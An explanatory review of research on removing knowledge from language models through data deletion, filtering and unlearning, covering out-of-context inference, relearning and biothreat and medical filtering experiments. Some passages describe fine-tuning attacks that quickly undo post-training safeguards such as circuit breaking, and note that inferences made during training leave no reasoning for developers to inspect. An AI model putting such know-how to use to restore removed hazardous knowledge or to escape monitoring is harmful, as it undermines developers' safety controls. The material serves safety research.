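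In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested attribution while small models learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and computer code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, but the test required adding and then multiplying, an order they had never seen.

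The attribution method, MAGIC, traces a text's effect through the actual training steps, so it should capture learning better than a formula applied to a finished model. In the larger model, with 152 million parameters, its predictions over windows of 100 steps had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining. Over the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed. After Lee and colleagues fixed this, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.22, close to chance.

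The rankings of individual passages also did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. This is a serious problem for deletion, because retraining from scratch is always a new run, and different passages may matter most in it.

The effect of each format was much more consistent across runs than the effect of each passage. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model from the point when it had just begun to solve the test problems, but with one format removed.

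| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

A skill can disappear when a developer removes one category of data, even though ranking individual documents does not reliably identify the skill's source. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the models may have failed partly because they could not lay out the answer. This is more likely because the explanations in words covered the same kind of calculation and did not make up for the loss.

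Deletion experiments confirm that a model's knowledge of a fact has identifiable sources, which include more than the sentences that state the fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gave an English model further training on Persian text and then tested it on facts in Persian. The model scored 30.1% when training left out every sentence that names both the subject and the answer. It scored 24.4% when training left out every sentence that mentions the subject, about the same as the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed accuracy. The paper suggests that the model had linked subjects and answers that appear in different sentences of the same document. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but did not always prevent it.

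Other experiments show that reasoning can develop from training data with much less factual content. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removed cues about specific entities during pretraining, so that the models would rely less on remembered facts. The models still did well on standard tests of language and reasoning, and became better at answering questions from a supplied text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) began training with abstract, structured data that has no real-world subject matter. Models then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics.

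A model can learn part of a reasoning skill from data unrelated to the subject it later applies the skill to. Deleting every document about a subject, even a hazardous one, should remove many specialist facts but leave general methods that the model learned from other data.

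## What a model can infer from the data that remains

A model can use the general methods that survive a deletion to rebuild some of the deleted content. A developer might remove every document that states a fact but leave many that each give a hint about it. The model can then infer the fact by combining the hints during training, or by combining what it has learned with information that a user supplies in a prompt.

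### Inferring an unstated fact during training

In out-of-context reasoning, a model infers something never stated in its training data from evidence spread across many training documents, without that evidence in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a model could recover a dangerous fact this way after a developer had censored every direct statement of it, using harmless facts as stand-ins. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact without stating it.

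In the main experiment, the researchers hid the identities of five cities behind code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each training document gave only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, for instance that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

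After training on about 5,000 documents per city, GPT-3.5 correctly named a coded city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. On a multiple-choice question about a common food in the coded city, with four wrong options taken from nearby countries, the model gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the fine-tuning documents mentioned food, so the model had to connect the code name with a country and then use what it had already learned about that country. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5 on the city questions.

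The method worked less well for less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training, which had made famous cities much more likely answers. They chose five famous cities for the main experiment to avoid this problem, so the 56% would probably be lower for randomly chosen cities.

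A second task tested whether models can add up statistical evidence. Each document reported one flip of a named coin, and biased coins landed on one side with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8. The models trained on 1,500 documents per coin, more than the minimum of 122 flips needed to tell these probabilities apart with 90% reliability. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the preference was stronger in models whose coin had a bias of 0.8. The researchers could tell from the strength of the preference alone which kind of coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. The models had therefore learned the difference but could not report it correctly.

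In a third task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name, from single input-output pairs. The model could then write a correct definition for most of them and work backwards from an output to an input. The results varied in ways that are hard to explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, for which it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Rarity does not explain this, because in a separate run the model could define x + 883.

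The names may have helped by giving the model something to attach each inference to. In a version of the task without names, each model trained on a mixture of two functions and then had to pick both from a list of five. The models did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

Treutlein and colleagues also checked when the inference took place. They put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and did not let it write out any reasoning. On the cities and the coins, this model did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the answers during training, instead of recalling the documents and combining them when asked a question. This makes the process hard to monitor, because it leaves no written reasoning for a developer to inspect.

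These experiments made inference easier than it would be after a real deletion. The fine-tuning data consisted of thousands of documents about the same few hidden facts, whereas hints in web text are scattered among unrelated material. The model was also told in every prompt that each code stood for a real city. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about hazardous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning. But they also pointed out that more varied data might help a model connect hints, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

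### Connecting descriptions with examples

The hidden city is a case of induction, in which a model finds the pattern behind many observations. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of these habits, with no examples of the chatbots' replies.

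They then started a conversation in which the model's earlier replies were in German, and asked it for its name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time. But it also gave that name 49% of the time when there were no earlier replies, so the German text accounts for only part of the result. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots from their replies, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

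In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A copy already trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that training needed all seven. The first copy also began to call itself Axolotl more often, but this later faded, perhaps because further training made it forget the name.

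The second experiment suggests that a description can make a behaviour easier to learn even if no document demonstrates it. If a developer deletes every worked example of a skill but keeps descriptions of it, the model may relearn the skill quickly. However, the experiment covered only one invented chatbot and one model, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

### Forgetting one of several connected facts

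Strong inference limits which facts a developer can delete. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and the developer wants the model to forget only C. If the model knows A and B and always draws the conclusion, deleting the documents that state C has no lasting effect. The developer could delete A or B as well, but that would remove knowledge worth keeping. Weakening the model's ability to make inferences would damage it for almost every other purpose. Training the model to make an exception for C would be what Yoon and colleagues call suppression, since both premises would still be in the parameters.

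To remove one fact from a model, a developer may also have to delete other facts that imply it. Suppose six towns lie along a straight road that runs from west to east, and 15 documents, one for each pair of towns, state how far east or west one town is from the other. Five well-chosen documents are enough to work out the other ten. If the developer deletes only the distance between the towns of Ashby and Brook, a model can recalculate it from the position of any third town relative to both, or by a longer route through several towns. The smallest deletion that blocks every route removes all five documents that involve Ashby or all five that involve Brook, which leaves the model unable to work out where that town is relative to any other.

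If a model draws every valid conclusion from what it knows, deleting documents cannot make it forget a conclusion while it still knows the premises. A developer therefore cannot choose an arbitrary subset of connected facts for the model to forget, whether by retraining it or by using an approximate method that aims to match retraining.

The argument is weaker for real models and real facts. The experiments with cities and functions show that models miss many valid conclusions, so deleting only C will often work at least in part. Some facts, such as a stranger's phone number, also can't be inferred from anything else, and a group of facts with few links to the rest of the data can be deleted together with little other loss. The limit is stricter for models that are better at inference and for subjects whose facts are more densely connected.

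### Losing combinations of rare examples

Deleting a document can also remove knowledge that the document doesn't contain. If a model can learn a fact only from that document, deleting the document removes both the fact and every conclusion that requires it.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* analyses this situation in a simple linear model, which predicts a number by adding up a weight for each feature present in an example. A few features are common, but most are rare, and some appear only once in the training data. The study proves that with noise-free data, a model that fits its training examples perfectly learns the right weight for most of these rare features. The model can then predict the number for examples that combine several of them, even though no training example did. A feature that never appears in training keeps a weight of zero.

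Deleting the only training example of a rare feature changes the feature's weight from its correct value to zero, so every prediction that involves the feature is wrong by that value. Ten such features form 45 possible pairs. Deleting one feature's example would make the predictions for nine of those pairs wrong, although none of the nine was in the training data.

The study also tested neural networks on images. Each example consisted of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. The researchers added ten unfamiliar written characters, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one only once during training. They tested the networks on examples that contained two of these characters. For comparison, they trained other copies with a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented the networks from memorizing.

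| How the network processed the three pictures | Test error with memorization | Test error without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then added the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combined them with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then combined them with a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Networks that processed each picture separately could combine two characters they had seen once each, but only if they had memorized them. The network that processed all three pictures together failed whether or not it had memorized the characters, so the ability to combine memorized examples also depends on a model's design.

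The researchers used a penalty to suppress memorization instead of deleting data, and the penalty may have harmed the networks in other ways. Deletion should still have at least as large an effect here, because the researchers assigned the characters' values themselves, so a network that never saw a character would have no other way to learn its value. A developer who deletes rare documents to remove a hazard can therefore also remove inferences that depend on them, including useful ones that no search of the training data would reveal.

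### Reversed facts and two-step questions

One known weakness, the reversal curse, limits what models infer from retained data. A model that has read "*The Glass Orchard* was written by Mara Venn" (an invented example) may correctly say who wrote the book but fail to say what Mara Venn wrote. Language models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, so training on this sentence gives the model practice in producing the author's name after the title, but little practice in the reverse. Grosse and colleagues observed the same asymmetry when they estimated the influence of training passages.

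Deleting documents can unintentionally leave a retrained model unable to answer one form of a question, even though the fact is still in its training data. This may happen when the deleted documents state the fact in one order and the retained documents state it only in the other.

The reversal curse does not apply to everything a model learns. In the experiment with arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could find an input from an output although it had only seen them in the opposite order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because it had learned a simple rule and had learned how to invert such rules in earlier training. An arbitrary link between a name and a title has no rule to invert, so models should be better at reversing procedures than isolated facts.

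The second weakness is in answering questions that require combining two facts, such as "In which country was the author of *The Glass Orchard* born?" To answer immediately, a model has to identify the author and recall the author's birthplace without first writing out the author's name. In the research published up to early 2025 that Imran and colleagues review, models could often reason from a single fact in their training data, and their accuracy rose steadily with model size, but they struggled to chain several facts together.

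Treutlein and colleagues got mixed results on two-step inference. To answer a question about food in a coded city, GPT-3.5 had to infer the country from the code and then a dish from the country, and it often did both. The second step used common knowledge from its original training. When the model had to apply one newly learned function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. Two-step inference therefore seems easier when at least one step is already familiar.

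Both weaknesses matter less if a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It can write down the author's name, then use it to recall the birthplace. For a reversed question, it can list candidate books and check who wrote each one, although this works only if the right book is on the list. Errors still accumulate over longer chains. If a model recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, it will recall five in a row only about 59% of the time, unless it can detect its mistakes and try again.

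How much knowledge appears to survive deletion therefore depends on the test. Auditors who ask for immediate answers may find that a deleted fact is gone, even though the retrained model could work it out in a few written steps. The experiments on coded cities and invented chatbots also used models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker at reasoning than models from late 2026.

### A model trained only on text from before 1931

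A prompt can supply information that the retained data lacks. To see how far this can replace missing training data, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions dating from before 1931. Digital computers did not yet exist, so talkie should know nothing about programming them. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on recent web pages.

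They compared pairs of such models, of increasing scale, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and a model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, whose training data included code. But they solved some, and their results improved slowly with scale.

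Every correct solution was either a single line, such as a program that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. The most interesting prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the program that decodes it. The model copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. This one success is weak evidence, however, because a model that copied the program and made small changes more or less at random could also have found the answer in 100 attempts.

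Even the large gap between the twins comes only partly from the missing subject. Software had to transcribe the old text from scanned pages, which introduces many errors. In Levine and colleagues' controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On general tests, talkie came close to its twin in basic language understanding and work with numbers, but fell behind on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed about half of the knowledge gap.

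The filter also let some later text through. An earlier, smaller version of talkie produced the names of laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A careful newspaper reader in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have known the names of his laws. This information more likely came from misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. When a model produces information that its developer tried to delete, the developer should look for missed documents before concluding that the model inferred it.

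Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) met the same problem when they trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details that digitization projects and later editors had added, but still describe complete removal as difficult. To check the result, they measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to those of earlier events, while a modern model showed little difference. This suggests that the filtering removed most later knowledge, but an average over many events can't rule out individual leaks.

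The leaks that Levine and colleagues describe are unlikely to include much Python, so the programming test probably does show that the model learned from the prompt. A few examples let it imitate programs and modify them slightly, but did not make up for the large amount of code its twin had trained on.

Further training closed more of the gap. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned both talkie and a model pretrained on web data on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. On a version of SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real bugs, talkie solved 4.48% of 446 tasks (±0.69 percentage points) and the other model solved 5.75% (±1.04), so the stated ranges overlap. Both scores are very low, so the test could easily miss a large difference in ability. The result does show that a model can learn to fix a few real bugs even if its original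 training data predates the computer.

### Returning deleted knowledge through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "ununlearning" for the return of deleted knowledge through the prompt. Language models can use information in a prompt almost immediately, an ability called in-context learning. Even if a developer removes every document about a board game and retrains the model perfectly, a user can paste the rules into a prompt, and the model may then play as if it had always known them.

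Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning can control what a model learns in training but not what it does in use. Even exact unlearning can't prevent a user from supplying the missing knowledge. They argue that developers who want to block certain content will also need filters on the model's inputs or outputs.

How much a user gains depends on what the prompt contains. If the user pastes in the deleted fact, the model adds nothing new by repeating it, although it may help the user understand or apply it. The user gains more by supplying only definitions or partial results from which the model can work out the rest. In the board-game example, someone who knows the rules but not how to win could get good strategic advice from a model that had never read about the game, because the model could work out a strategy using general reasoning skills, which deletion mostly leaves in place.

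A model that can search the web needs even less from the user because it can find the missing documents itself, so deletion mainly affects what it can do offline. But reading about a subject in a prompt is not always as useful as training on it. GPT-3.5 identified the coded cities after fine-tuning on thousands of documents but failed with up to 200 in its prompt, and talkie needed more than a few examples to write substantial programs. Open-book tests of models trained without data on a hazardous subject measure this difference directly.

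### The gap between what follows and what a model derives

Information theory gives an exact way to describe facts that the retained data already implies. Treat F and R as random, and let H(F | R) be the number of bits of uncertainty about F that remain for someone who knows R. If R fully determines F, as when R contains premises from which everything in F follows, this uncertainty is zero. For any model M, it follows that

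I(F; M | R) ≤ H(F | R) = 0.

The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has R could learn about F from the model. It can't be negative, so it must be zero. This holds even for the original model, which trained on the deleted documents in F but contains no information about them beyond what R already gives.

For a retrained model, the left side is zero even when R does not determine F. The retrained model depends only on R and the random choices made in training, which are independent of F, so it contains no information about F beyond what R contains. In this sense retraining always succeeds, no matter how much the new model can still say about the subject.

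The equation treats everything that follows from R as known, however difficult the derivation, so it does not imply that a retrained model can infer F. A real model also stores only a small part of its training data and may have lost some of the premises. R therefore sets an upper limit on what the retrained model can infer about F without new information, and the model may infer far less.

Factoring shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the deleted document states that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, while the retained data contains the number 8,051 and the rules of arithmetic. The retained data determines the factors, and a model can find them by trying one divisor after another. If the number were instead the product of two secret 300-digit primes, the retained data would still determine the factors, but finding them would be extremely hard, and much of the encryption on the internet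 relies on that difficulty. Deleting the document that lists the factors would in practice remove them from the model, even though it would remove no information in the sense of the equation.

The hidden city is a milder example. Exact distances to three known places are normally enough to locate a point on a map. GPT-3.5 had hundreds of approximate distances, which were enough to locate the city, but it still mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

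Better models can derive conclusions that are too hard for weaker ones. When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same kind of fine-tuning data about the coded cities, GPT-4 was better at naming the cities and at predicting their distances to other places, with a typical error of about 180 kilometres compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. The two models' earlier training may also have differed, so the comparison does not isolate reasoning ability. Still, a deletion that keeps one model from reaching a conclusion may not stop a stronger model trained on the same retained data.

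The factors of a number and the position of a city both follow from the retained data. In experimental sciences, the retained data often narrows down the answer without settling it. If it leaves eight equally likely possibilities, H(F | R) is 3 bits, and even a perfect reasoner would be right only one time in eight. A list of eight possibilities may still be useful to someone who can test them all in a laboratory.

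A random password lies at the other extreme. Ten characters chosen independently from a set of 64 have about a billion billion possible combinations, or 60 bits of uncertainty, and nothing in the retained data narrows them down. Better reasoning brings a model closer to the limit of what it can infer from its retained data, but to go further it needs new information from a prompt, a search or an experiment.

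## Language models trained without a hazardous or medical domain

Researchers can measure what a model knows after a deletion by training two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the same data with a whole subject filtered out, and testing both on that subject. The first model's score estimates p(D) and the second's estimates p(R). In several such experiments, the model trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on at least some tests. These results are the strongest evidence against the simple claim that knowledge survives the deletion of the documents that contain it.

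### Filtering out biothreat research

The most detailed test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed research relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and question-and-answer examples.

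Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training set, and about 92% of the web documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Both stages together take less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

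The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the term list. It removed 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the last part of training. On a set of labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the deleted documents included plenty of ordinary biology and medicine.

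To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a proxy benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as which viruses can carry genes into cells that are not dividing. The team prepared two versions, a multiple-choice test without the questions that are easiest to guess and a cloze test. In the cloze test, the researchers give the model only the question, without the list of options, and check to which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length.

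| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 25% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the cloze test, so any surviving knowledge was too small to measure. Its other abilities barely changed. Three variants that used the classifier in one or both parts of training gave similar results, with cloze scores between 25% and 27%. In the variant that used the classifier only in the last part, the researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, and the MMLU score stayed at 44.8%.

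The removal looks much less complete on the multiple-choice test. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered model 10 points above, so more than half of the original advantage seems to have remained.

### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Some of that advantage probably comes from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full WMDP-Bio benchmark right, perhaps because question writers tend to qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. The filtered model scored 39.9% on the same questions, which is worse than always choosing the longest answer.

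This matters because the estimate of surviving knowledge, p(R) − g, depends on g, the chance of guessing correctly. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full benchmark. About 54% of its knowledge seems to survive filtering if g is 25%, but none seems to if g is 46%. The right value of g for a particular model is probably between the two, since the model may have only partly learned to exploit such patterns.

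O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. The models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The team made the harder test in the table by removing the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right. Some clues remained. The counts imply that the same models would get between 27% and 34% of the other 868 questions right from the options alone, only slightly below the filtered model's 35.4%. The comparison is rough, because larger models may know enough biology to recognize a true statement among false ones without the question.

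An experiment with false information also suggests that the benchmark scores measure more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to make their content wrong, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. This often raised the models' benchmark scores, although false papers should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

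Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with the test format. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points and the gap remained, so the filtered model's low score seems to reflect missing knowledge.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained matching pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. Since guessing gives 25%, the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing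 (5.8 of 8.7 points).

Much of the contrast between a result near chance and a reduction of one third comes from the choice of test. On the full biology benchmark, which includes easily guessed questions, the strictest filter of O'Brien and colleagues also left about 54% of the advantage over chance. The filtering differed too. Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that did no significant damage to harmless abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Choosing answers by length alone gives a score of 46% on the biology questions. Neither of the Anthropic models came near that score, so they can't have relied on answer length consistently, but the scores don't show how much of the remaining 5.8 points is knowledge.

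One of the Anthropic filters failed completely, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on everything. Chen and colleagues had built several classifiers and tested them on artificial documents. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the failed filter used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The smaller classifier worked better alone, although it had scored slightly lower on the artificial documents. Real web pages probably differ too much from those documents for the scores to apply to them, so a developer who wants to know what a filter removes has to train a model on the filtered data.

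### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to avoid leaving scraps of unwanted text, as happened with French in GPT-2's training data. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

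A token classifier estimates whether each token is medical from the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A separate classifier for whole documents labelled 18% of them as medical, but around half of the tokens in those were not medical. Removing whole documents therefore misses many short medical passages and discards a lot of unrelated text.

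Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. Masking keeps the tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. In a series of models with 521 million parameters, masking reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, and it did less damage to biology knowledge.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from American medical licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on scores in other subjects.

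When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained without medical documents also mentioned food, but confused botulism with infections such as salmonella. The model trained with masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how a cold differs from Covid, all the filtered models began to compare temperatures, as if "cold" referred to the weather. Another language model graded many such answers and rated those from the token-filtered models at most about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

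The filtered models could still recognize medicine as a subject. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and it separated medical from other tokens nearly as well in the large filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. But in small models trained with token filtering, it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### The meaning of a 7,000-fold slowdown

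Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown in computation. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text.

For the model with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. This means that nearly all the computation spent on training the filtered model did nothing to help it predict medical text, not that the model runs more slowly.

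Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size, and a 7,000-fold difference in computation corresponds to an 84-fold difference in size. On medical text, the model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. This is smaller than any model in their main series, so the estimate probably involves some extrapolation. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters.

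Some knowledge therefore survives both kinds of filtering, but in very different amounts. A language model with 22 million parameters can predict common words and grammar, which helps with any text, but may have learned almost no medicine. One with 330 million could have learned some common medical facts. This fits the answers about botulism, in which only the document-filtered model linked the illness to food.

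The calculation also shows that a score near chance on an exam doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. In early experiments, even unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on the exams for the results to be useful. A filtered model with as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered 330-million-parameter model would therefore fail the exam too, despite having some medical knowledge.

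The slowdown was greater for larger models, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective with scale. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models, so the gap widened. If the trend continues, a much larger filtered model would be further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but still better at medicine than any of the filtered models in this study.

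### Documents that the filter misses

All these results depend on finding nearly all the text that should be removed. Rathi and Radford tested this by reversing some of their classifier's labels, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting a weak classifier to remove more text made up for its errors, but the model lost some other knowledge. When they left the first 40% of a training run unfiltered, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models had forgotten individual texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. General knowledge of a subject seems to last longer, probably because later text keeps drawing on it.

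In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) examined what a model can still learn about a removed subject from documents the filter misses and from neighbouring subjects. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and articles about the Earth and the environment. The model trained with the strict filter was worse at predicting biology articles than the one trained with the weak filter, so the latter had learned some biology from the neighbouring subjects. But the strict filter also reduced the model's knowledge of those subjects.

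Shilov and colleagues' alternative is knowledge localization, which keeps all the training data and confines what the model learns about one subject to a small part of the model. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

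This method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter, and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It also made training less efficient, with a loss equal to about 5% of the training computation. Shilov and colleagues judged the models only by how well they predicted text, because models this small can't answer difficult questions.

They explained the advantage with a simpler experiment, which aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a filter misses a Spanish story, the model learns Spanish from it as usual. With localization, even the unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters, because the model already used those for Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, yet the finished model knew only as much Spanish as if it had trained normally on 965,000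 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

Localization can therefore remove knowledge that would survive an imperfect deletion followed by retraining. A developer has to plan for localization before training, as with the shards of Bourtoule and colleagues, and it does not remove facts that can be inferred from what remains in the model.

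### How quickly filtered models relearn

A model might fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something prevents it from using the knowledge it has. Further training on the missing subject helps distinguish these cases. If the knowledge is still in the parameters, a little training should bring it back, but a model that never learned the subject has to learn it from scratch.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. A model trained on all the data and then treated with RMU, a common approximate unlearning method, needed only 13 million tokens. The model with the weak filter needed 85 million, and the models with the strict filter or localization needed 92 million. The weak filter had removed biology articles containing about 137 million tokens, so that model needed around two thirds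 as much text to catch up. This suggests that it had kept little specific knowledge of biology, and that RMU had mostly hidden what the original model knew.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 24,453 papers about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved on biothreat questions but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions.

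The advantage was smaller in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Their largest model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. They measured how well the model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. A model may regain a subject's style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. Even so, how slowly a model relearns a subject seems to depend on how thoroughly the filter removed it.

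Ten thousand steps is also not much of an obstacle by itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run it could easily run it longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers in those datasets were published research, and an attacker who has collected the deleted documents already has the information in them.

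### Reading the missing facts in a prompt

The filtered models could still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The closed-book version gave a model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.
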